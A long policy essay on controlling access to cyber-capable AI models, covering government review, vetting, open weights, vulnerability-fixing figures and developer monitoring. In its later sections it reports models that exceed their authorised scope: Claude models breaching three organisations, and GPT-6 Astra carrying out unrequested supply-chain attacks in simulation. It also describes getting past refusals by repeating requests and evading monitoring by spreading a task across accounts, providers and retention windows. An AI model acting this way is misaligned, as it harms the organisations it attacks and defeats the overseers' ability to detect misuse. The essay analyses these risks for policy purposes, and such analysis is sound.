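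A reasonable argument for testing at home first is that sharing an unreleased model creates another chance for somebody to steal it. But flaws in widely used software affect every country that runs it, and the British institute has spent years learning how to test these models. Leaving the institute out also removed an independent check on Mythos 5.1.

### What a fair process would require

Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained that the administration was choosing users company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Investors and executives told Axios in *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that they also wanted rules instead of ad hoc decisions. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that governments may review dual-use models and proposes standards for doing it fairly.

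De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict before training ends whether the government will review a model. They currently cannot because the threshold is classified. A public threshold could instead be based on the amount of computing used in training. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Computing is easy to measure in advance, but a developer can stay under the threshold and then improve the model with further training that takes little computing. De Mooy would therefore use a public threshold only to decide which models to examine, and judge the danger by testing them.

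Reviews also need a deadline with a set consequence if the government misses it. The order allows up to 30 days but does not say what happens on day 31. After that, De Mooy would let the developer release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The risk of letting a dangerous model through is small in practice, because the government can still act after release. In June, the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 three days after its launch.

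The choice of users falls furthest short of De Mooy's standards, because neither the criteria nor the list of users is public and there is no known way to appeal. She asks for written reasons and an appeal to a second authority when a developer disagrees with a decision, and a rejected hospital or research group would need the same. They could not enforce Trump's executive order in court, because it contains the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights.

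A secret list also makes favouritism hard to rule out. In March, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company sought limits on military use of its models. No public evidence shows that this dispute led to the export directive, but without written reasons Anthropic's customers could not be sure. De Mooy wants annual figures on how many models the government reviews, how long it takes and what it decides. But the government seems to be becoming less open. Days after Trump signed the order, she writes, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to stop publishing its assessments.

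#### What has to stay secret

Some secrecy is necessary. If the NSA published its tests, attackers would learn which capabilities it fears most, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Siméon Campos, founder of an AI start-up, told Axios that AI companies might game any benchmarks used in regulation. An honest explanation for refusing an applicant could also expose an informant or an intercepted message.

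The US government has faced this problem before in export control. For decades, De Mooy points out, it published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. It could do the same with AI by publishing the kinds of capability that lead to a review and withholding the test questions.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the rules on who qualifies. Telling a water company that it needs phishing-resistant logins and a named security lead reveals no intelligence. Anthropic already publishes long lists of acceptable evidence for its tiers. A hostile state can read these lists, but it still has to deceive the reviewer to get access.

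The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It also suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, help test models, because the NSA's director currently both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision, but the process would take somewhat longer.

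Even if an agency publishes its criteria, it could use information in a classified file to refuse an applicant that meets them all. If the applicant could appeal to an official outside the agency who is cleared to read the file, that official could at least check that the secret reason exists.

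## The case for general release and the evidence on a defensive head start

Some critics reject the idea that anyone should decide who gets a restricted model, whether through short lists, verification, institutional review or government approval. They want developers to release capable models to everyone, and they want the effort now going into access rules to go into making software harder to attack.

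### The argument against vetting

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest version of the argument in its essay *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026). It argues that every restriction gives a few companies and US agencies more control over who can use AI and what answers they get.

Restrictions can also serve a developer's commercial interests. When Fable 5 launched, a filter checked requests for distillation, a technique rivals can use to imitate a model. If the filter flagged a request, Fable 5 switched the user to a weaker model without telling them. Researchers accused Anthropic of hampering open-source AI, and on 11 June the company apologised and made these switches visible.

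Most defenders are still outside the programmes. A hospital that is never admitted to one will get a comparable model when it is released to the public, at the same time as attackers do.

Critics expect any head start from the restrictions to be short. The Stimson Center relied on an estimate by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, and concluded that an open equivalent of Mythos would be widely available within a year. Uren (2026), in a Lawfare newsletter on 26 June, argued that progress in open-weight models had already made the debate over Mythos moot. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned organisations that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated.

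The Stimson Center argues that the remaining time should go to faster patching and sturdier infrastructure. It criticises the Trump administration for instead proposing to cut the cybersecurity agency CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027. But vetting users did not cause that proposal, and a government can fund this work while a developer restricts its model. The think tank also concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos because it was the first model of its kind. It mainly objects to treating restrictions as a lasting solution.

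### Safeguarded release and open weights

Some opponents of vetting would be content with a model like Fable. Anyone can use it, but the developer still runs filters, watches for misuse and can ban a user or withdraw the model. In May, Anthropic described general release as its goal, and it released Fable in June.

Fable's filters still block much of the work that professional defenders need help with, so a safeguarded release cannot fully replace a restricted programme. This is one reason others want open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several benefits. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or discontinue it. Customers who lost access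 to Fable in June have good reason to value that last benefit. The Stimson Center adds that open models are cheaper to adapt to the needs of countries outside the West.

But a developer that releases its model's weights loses most ways of preventing misuse. It cannot monitor users, ban them or recall the model, and anyone with the weights can often undo its trained refusals easily. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also argues that no laboratory can enforce guardrails on such models. In AISI's tests, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped with exploit development and offensive operations without objecting, according to The Decoder.

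Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours of receiving the June directive, but nobody can do that to a copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro on a criminal's server. The case for open weights therefore needs stronger evidence than the case for a model like Fable.

### How long the head start lasts

The dispute between selective access and general release depends largely on the defensive head start, the period when defenders have a capability that attackers do not yet have. If that period lasts only a few weeks, or defenders do little with it, restricting the model achieves little.

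AISI estimated in July 2026 that two leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

AISI gave every model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which tested skills such as reverse engineering or web exploitation. It also had the models attack simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. For each open model, AISI looked for a closed model that had performed about as well and compared their release dates. The table adds a later estimate from the research group Epoch AI.

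| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI 32-step attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI 32-step attack | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's cyber index | The best closed models of the time | 6 to 7 months |

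AISI's headline range leaves out the worst result for the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far in the 32-step attack than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model of its day. AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

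A more serious limitation is that both open models had caught up only with closed models older than Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, stalled after about step 11 of 32 in one of them. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would make a similarly large jump. If one did so after the same delay as before, it would match Mythos Preview between early August and early November.

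#### Later estimates

AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 shortly before its planned release as an open-weight model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published on 23 July 2026, describes a test of how well a model could turn a known vulnerability into a complete exploit. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models.

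Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may have closed most of the remaining gap. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that it matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, considers it the first open model to reach the level of Mythos. His account implies that Z.ai released the weights by mid-September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But a lag of six to seven months would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of February or March, so it was probably still slightly behind Mythos Preview on Epoch's index.

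GLM-5.3 is capable enough to worry about. Lambert reports that Epoch used it to build a website that could steal files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited. An attacker would still have to lure victims to the site.

#### Checking Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. OpenAI was ahead of this forecast. AISI names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview as the two April models that made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

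In August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found two previously unknown flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine to escape a protective sandbox. It had also found more than 400 flaws in an operating system kernel that could give an intruder greater privileges. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, Z.ai had caught up by September. Two companies are not "many", but the period Anthropic gave has only just begun.

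These two cases affect the head start differently. Anyone, including attackers, can download GLM-5.3, but OpenAI vets the users of GPT-5.6-Cyber, so that model's existence does not by itself give attackers the same capability.

Closed models have also improved. In tests that AISI published on 1 December, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, although the network had no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), a typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, there were no human defenders, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than intended. The result suggests that defenders with access to the newest closed models have a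 new head start over attackers who rely on open ones, but it does not show that these models can break into any well-defended company.

### What Glasswing found and what got fixed

By 22 May, Glasswing's roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, a figure Anthropic repeated in June. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

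Some partners used their head start to fix vulnerabilities. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release. By July, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in total. However, Anthropic's May and June announcements did not give the total number of vulnerabilities partners had fixed, and no such figure appears to be public.

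Much more information is available about Anthropic's separate effort to scan open-source projects itself. The May figures come from Anthropic's progress report and from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post that copied them from the dashboard. The latest totals come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
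|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of reported flaws still unpatched tripled. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Only 1,862 of the reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates, and Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report many more. It had also sent maintainers 3,225 reports without an outside review.

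#### How many of the findings matter

The 94.2% figure overstates how useful the findings are. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the figure includes duplicates, as well as real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

Claude also overestimates severity. In May, the reviewers confirmed the severity of only 62.4% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Anthropic did not say who rated the partners' 10,000 flaws, so that total may be inflated too.

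The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, had a worse experience with OSS Scanner, a free scanning service that Anthropic launched in October. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), they decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. One project is a small sample, but curl's volunteers still had to read every report.

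#### The dispute over 217 fixes

VulnCheck, a security company where Garrity works, counts only 217 fixes, based on Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The dashboard shows 629. The ledger's count is almost certainly too low, since VulnCheck itself tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that it could attribute to Anthropic. VulnCheck reported just 15 new fixes between September and November, while the dashboard total rose by 208, from 421 to 629, over roughly the same period.

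The 217 fixes come from a ledger that covers Anthropic's open-source scanning and leaves out most of what partners found in their own code. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, presented them as the result of Project Glasswing as a whole, which can't be right because Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox.

VulnCheck also misread the roughly 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as evidence that other people had found the flaws while Anthropic's reports were pending. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity had better evidence of delay in September, when he identified 18 flaws that had patches before Anthropic reported them.

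Even by Anthropic's higher count, most reported flaws have no known patch. Schneier noticed this in June and was suspicious of the data. Slow repair explains much of the lack of patches, but the conflicting totals give outsiders good reason to remain suspicious.

### Why finding flaws may not make anyone safer

A vulnerability stays just as exploitable after a defender finds it. SRLabs, a security consultancy, says that maintainers of open-source software must then accept the report, add a fix and release a new version, which users must adopt. Anthropic's 629 patches have reached only the stage where maintainers have added a fix, and Anthropic does not know how widely users have installed them.

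Publishing a patch can increase the danger to everyone who has not yet installed it, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic warns that Mythos-class models make delays in installing patches more dangerous by reducing the time and cost of writing an exploit.

The open-source figures give a rough idea of how much a head start can achieve. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched flaws rose by 532, or about 100 a month. At that pace, maintainers could patch 400 to 700 flaws in a head start of four to seven months, but clearing November's backlog would take almost four years. Over the same period, the number of reports rose by about 650 a month.

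These numbers are imperfect, because Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and some of the reported flaws do not need repair. Maintainers may also have fixed the worst flaws first, in which case the first few hundred patches removed a large part of the risk. In May, many reports were too recent to have led to a patch, but this no longer explains the backlog. Even if all 629 patches had gone to the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those flaws would still have had no known patch in November. Some of that 60% will be false alarms, because Anthropic sent 1,129 of the early reports without checking them, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

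#### What would speed up repair

Companies repair their own code much faster than volunteers repair open-source projects. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning product, customers used the publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says this is largely because companies can change their own code without going through volunteer maintainers.

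This helps the case for general release, at least for organisations with their own programmers. They can find and fix flaws without waiting for an invitation, and a stronger public model would probably help them do more. General release could have the opposite effect on open-source software. If a thousand organisations scanned the same library with a Mythos-class model, and the library had only two maintainers, those two might receive a thousand reports, many about the same bug.

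Money for reviewers would help more. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, points to $12.5 million in grants that the Linux Foundation announced in March to help maintainers sort and fix reported flaws. Seven technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, funded them. The shortage extends beyond maintainers. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, the US standards agency NIST moved about 29,000 published vulnerabilities in its backlog to a "Not Scheduled" category.

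Defenders can also reduce risk without repairing flaws one by one. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that Anthropic used Claude to look for code that outsiders could reach unnecessarily in 25 open-source projects. One was OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote machines. By moving security checks earlier, its maintainers cut the amount of code that someone could reach before logging in by about a fifth. Any unknown flaws in the code no longer exposed before login are now harder to exploit. A count of patched vulnerabilities does not include this benefit.

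### What would settle the dispute

Some people had warned that Mythos would cause a disaster if criminals got hold of it. Lambert, who favours open models, has proposed checking such warnings against what actually happened. In early autumn, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence of unusual harm and suggested that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine.

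His comparison is flawed because vendors had spent five months repairing software with Mythos and other models by September, so attackers using GLM-5.3 faced better-defended targets than they would have in April. A quiet month might mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the head start worked.

The quiet had ended by 30 October, when Lambert wrote about "Black October", a run of critical vulnerability disclosures, including some in GitLab, accompanied by more reports of hacking. He still largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. His account does not establish that attackers used open models, or that Glasswing partners had already found the flaws involved.

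VulnCheck's exploitation data is just as hard to interpret. The company found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it attributed to Anthropic, and it takes this as a sign that the findings are of little use to attackers. But a vulnerability that maintainers patched before any attacker knew about it would also count as unexploited.

A more direct test would use an open-weight model to search the 7 April versions of the software, from before Glasswing began. Researchers could count how many of the partners' serious findings the model rediscovered, then check how many users had installed a patch for each by the day the model was released. The head start would have protected people if most of the rediscovered flaws were gone from most machines by then. If the model found mostly different flaws, repairing the partners' findings would have done less good, because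 attackers could still use the others.

For this, researchers would need the dates when partners found each flaw, patched it and released the fix, a severity rating that didn't come from Claude, and figures on how many users had updated. Anthropic's ledger already provides some of this for open-source software. It lists 7,349 findings by hash, a digital fingerprint that lets outsiders check later whether Anthropic has changed the details. Once Anthropic publishes those details, anyone can see roughly how long a flaw went unfixed, although the dates come from Anthropic's own records. There appears to be no equivalent public ledger for the partners' own code.

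## Whether access restrictions hold

Short lists, identity checks, institutional review and government approval all depend on a restricted model staying with approved users, who use it for approved work. These measures can fail in four ways. An outsider can gain access, an approved user can misuse the model, a supplier's weak security can let someone bypass the developer's controls, or the model can do something harmful that nobody asked for.

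### Outsiders and a supplier's systems

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and a small group of outsiders reportedly started using it the same day. Bloomberg first reported this on 21 April. According to The Next Web's account of that report, *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), the group gathers information about unreleased AI models in a private Discord channel. Its members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is fairly strong evidence that they could use the model, although Anthropic confirmed much less.

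| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems | Anthropic |
| Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the supplier's | Anthropic |
| The group got in on 7 April, used the model regularly and still had access two weeks later | Bloomberg |
| Someone employed by one of Anthropic's contractors helped, at least in part | Bloomberg |
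| The group did not use the model for cyberattacks | Bloomberg |
| The group acted out of curiosity | The group, according to press reports |

If Bloomberg was right, the group used Anthropic's most closely guarded model for two weeks without Anthropic blocking them. The reassuring claims about how the group used the model are harder to check than whether they had access, because a live demonstration can prove that someone has a model but not what they did with it earlier.

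The outsiders used the model through a supplier's systems, and neither The Next Web nor Fortune reported that they copied its weights, the parameters needed to run it independently. Anthropic could therefore still cut off their access, which it could not do if they had a stolen copy. Fortune blurred this difference by saying in its headline that the group had "leaked" the model.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and said that each additional person made a leak more likely (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, 2026). He also concluded that if a random Discord group could get the model, China must already have it. A state could certainly recruit a contractor's employee, but the Discord group's success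 doesn't show that any state did, so his conclusion is a guess.

A simple calculation shows why Lindner's point about numbers is sound. Suppose each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance per year of sharing it or having it stolen, independently of everyone else.

| People with access | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% |
| 75 | 7% |
| 2,000 | 86% |
| 7,500 | 99.9% |

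The first two rows match the user limits for a single organisation in Anthropic's Specialized Access and Red Team Access. The last row is the total for 100 organisations with full Red Team allowances. A limit per organisation reduces the risk from each customer but does little to reduce the total risk once a programme has many customers. The one in 1,000 figure is invented. Most leaks would probably involve one account that the developer could close.

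However, this group reportedly came in through a contractor that worked for Anthropic, not through a Glasswing partner. The disputes over who should be admitted all concern customers, and Anthropic could have had the same breach however well it chose its fifty partners. The Next Web called the breach a failure of supplier security as much as of model governance. It also thought the breach could weaken Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, in which the company argued that it rigorously controls access to its most capable models.

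Suppliers have become more important since April because customers now reach restricted models by more routes. Anthropic lets approved organisations use its Cyber Verification Program through accounts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and offers its two lower tiers through other companies' platforms that run on Claude. This is convenient for security teams that already use one of these services, but each route adds another company whose staff and logins have to be secure.

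Customers must now also meet stricter conditions, such as using phishing-resistant logins and short-lived credentials, which should make a stolen password much less useful. But to prevent a repeat of what happened in April, a developer has to hold its own suppliers to the same standard.

### Approved users who misuse the model

A security testing firm with a contract to attack one company's network might use the same model access to attack that company's competitor. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits dual-use work "in excess of granted authorization". But the model usually can't check what the client authorised, so OpenAI can't enforce the rule by filtering requests alone.

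There is little public evidence on how often approved users do this. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September 2026, reported substantial evidence of attempted misuse over the previous few months. The cases ranged from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some with AI agents acting destructively on their own. Anthropic did not say whether anyone behind them had approval for a restricted programme. The developers also don't publish how many approved users they remove.

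Some of the cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. An outsider who uses them looks like an approved user, even if the developer vetted the customer properly and its staff are honest. A change in behaviour may be the only sign. If a hospital's security team normally reviews its own booking system and its account is suddenly used to analyse a bank's login page, the developer has reason to suspect a thief.

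The contractor's employee in the April incident falls between these categories. The employee apparently had legitimate access to some systems and helped outsiders use that access for something else. It is unclear from press reports whether the employee was ever allowed to use Mythos Preview.

Vetting can reduce this kind of misuse, but it can't guarantee how a user will behave later. An employee who applies for access honestly may later misuse it out of anger at being passed over for promotion.

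### Models that exceed their authorised scope

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. They had breached three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests dating back to April, and malicious code from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. Anthropic said it was analysing the incidents and planned an independent review with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

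A cybersecurity test is supposed to confine a model to systems set up for the test. If the setup is wrong and the model can reach real companies, it may attack one as if it were part of the test. That would be more a mistake by the testers than a failure of the model to follow instructions, but the difference matters little to the company attacked.

AISI's results come closer to measuring how often a model oversteps its limits. In September, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cybersecurity classifiers switched off. According to The Next Web, the model completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its permitted scope in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches a victim by tampering with something the victim gets from a supplier.

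The newer model completed such attacks more than four times as often, but it was not necessarily four times as inclined to try. AISI counted completed attacks, and a weaker model could make just as many attempts and fail at more of them. Completed attacks are still the ones that matter to the target's owner. These attacks took place in a simulation and harmed nobody outside it, and the rate could be much lower in ordinary work or with the classifiers on.

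#### Why vetting people does not help

Anthropic was running the tests in which its models broke into three organisations, and OpenAI was responsible for the agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer. No applicant could be better verified than the developer itself. A passport, a clean criminal record and ten years of penetration testing are some evidence of what a person intends to do, but nobody intended these break-ins.

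Approval may even increase the risk. An approved organisation gets fewer refusals and blocks, so if its model starts on an unauthorised attack, there is less to stop it. AISI's test with the classifiers off is closer to an approved user's access than to the public's, although some safeguards still apply to approved users.

Some of the requirements developers set for an applicant's computers do help. Red Team Access, for example, requires limits on outgoing network traffic, which can keep a model from reaching systems it shouldn't. The organisation is then responsible for isolating the model properly and supervising its work. To reduce this risk through admission rules, a developer should therefore give less weight to who the testers are and more to where they will run the model.

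### Monitoring approved users

A developer can also monitor how people use the model after granting them access. This can reveal stolen accounts and misuse that no access application would show. It may also reveal a misbehaving model. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) includes, among the risks the company wants to detect, an AI agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop.

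Automated filters can check each request as it arrives and then discard it, but some attacks only show up across many requests, so detecting them requires storing the requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns are also easier to recognise when software can compare requests made days apart or from different accounts.

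#### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has stored prompts and responses from its most capable models for 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these as Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The rule therefore applies even to a company that uses the public Fable model for accounting. Unless they have an exemption, members of the Cyber Verification Program must accept storage for every model they use in the programme, including Opus and Sonnet models that are not on the list.

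Anthropic's staff cannot read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one as potentially harmful, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records the access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless the data has been flagged or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. It says it does not train models on business customers' data without permission.

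Even with these protections, banks, law firms and drug companies may be breaking their own obligations if a supplier's employee reads privileged legal advice or a drug-safety report. Customers told Anthropic that when they add a company that holds their data, they also have to notify their own clients and update contracts. Security teams also worry that their stored prompts describe flaws they have not yet fixed.

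Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not adopt it. In August, OpenAI promised customers that they could keep zero data retention, and two weeks later Anthropic announced a way to restore it. Anthropic had already been working on this, but competition makes it difficult for one developer to monitor its customers more closely than its rivals do.

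#### Exemptions

For now, some customers can use the models without Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic offers eligible organisations zero data retention on Fable for internal business purposes until its new system is ready, though it can withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse. Eligible security teams that already have zero data retention can also keep it for Mythos 5.2. In both cases, Anthropic's filters still check requests as they arrive, but the company cannot look back over a month of them.

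The exemption covers only internal work, so a security company that builds a defensive product on Defense Access has to leave storage on. The Cyber Verification Program normally requires human review of flagged conversations, which Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, does not yet support. As of 2 December, an organisation could therefore join through Bedrock only if it was exempt from data retention, and a bank with no objection to storage would have to use another service.

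Zero data retention also excludes several features, including uploaded files and code execution, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention* as it stood on 4 December. Anthropic keeps an uploaded file until the customer deletes it or it expires, and it warns customers not to rely on the system to block the excluded features. An engineer whose employer has arranged zero data retention can therefore store a confidential document with Anthropic by accident.

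An organisation can switch on 30-day storage for one workspace (a separate area with its own settings) and keep zero data retention in the others. A law firm could use Fable to maintain its website without letting Anthropic store anything about its clients, as long as its lawyers don't use that workspace.

#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's longer-term answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers and released in an early version on 23 November. Prompts and responses must still be kept for 30 days, but customers can store them in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans them for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials.

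When the software flags a conversation, the customer gets an alert with details of it. Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the related data. Customers have to switch on their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review separately. If an organisation switches on only the storage, Anthropic's staff may still have the right to read flagged conversations.

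The system is free apart from cloud storage charges, which Anthropic expects to be small. Staffing is likely to be the larger burden because customers now have to review the alerts themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. A large bank already has people who do this, but a regional hospital may not, and an alert left unread over a weekend won't stop a thief in time.

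Alerts could be a particular problem for approved red teams, because the software scans for attempts to develop offensive cyber capabilities, which is these teams' normal work. Anthropic did not explain in its announcement how the scans would tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If the scans can't, the teams will soon learn to ignore the alerts.

#### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI has traditionally offered approved customers zero data retention with automated checks on each request. Its new system, Private Safety Processing, also looks for patterns across related requests. The content stays on the customer's infrastructure or, in another version, on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers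 in August.

When Private Safety Processing finds a risk, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity and can decide whether to act against the account. The customer sees the full alert and can share the conversation if it wants to appeal. By 30 November, the system had become compulsory for anyone using GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

OpenAI's undated developer documentation describes two other arrangements. OpenAI can tell a customer in writing that a particular model no longer qualifies for zero data retention. Under Private Retention, OpenAI then stores the customer's content in encrypted form, and no person reviews it unless the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which OpenAI reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI must give advance notice in both cases. This is fair to honest customers,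 but a dishonest customer could use the notice to stop misusing the model before retention begins.

The table shows what the developer can see under each arrangement. Even with zero data retention, OpenAI keeps images for manual review if it flags them as possible child sexual abuse material.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses are stored | What the developer's staff can see |
|---|---|---|
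| Anthropic, standard rule for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic, or in the cloud provider's environment on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, for 30 days | Flagged conversations, through approved reviewers |
| Anthropic, temporary zero data retention | Nowhere | No stored conversations |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with all options on | The customer's cloud account, for 30 days | An alert without the conversation |
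| OpenAI, default | OpenAI's monitoring logs, normally for up to 30 days | Logs that may include prompts and responses |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Infrastructure the customer controls | Category and severity of an alert |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Category and severity; content only if the law requires human review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's servers, for flagged content | Flagged content |

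#### What monitoring can miss

Sending alerts to the customer works well against a thief or a rogue employee, because an honest employer wants to know, but it works badly if the customer itself is dishonest. A testing firm that was a front for foreign spies would receive the alerts about its own attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI would each know that something had triggered an alert, and a long run of severe alerts should lead them to act, but they would have to judge the firm without seeing what it had done.

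The provider's inability to see private conversations can also hurt honest customers. A red team doing authorised work may trigger the same alert as a criminal. To keep its account, the team may then have to hand over the conversations it chose the private system to protect.

An attacker can also spread a task over time, across accounts or between companies. If two parts of the task are more than 30 days apart, the earlier requests may already be gone. Anthropic wants to compare activity across accounts, but this is probably harder when two customers keep their data in separate places under separate keys. If someone divides the task between Claude and GPT-6, each company has only part of the evidence.

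Even good monitoring often detects an attack only after it has started, because an agent can enter another company's network before the next scan. Real-time filters and network limits are more likely to prevent the first attack. Stored conversations are more useful for finding out who was responsible and stopping further attacks.

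## How a board decides whether to apply

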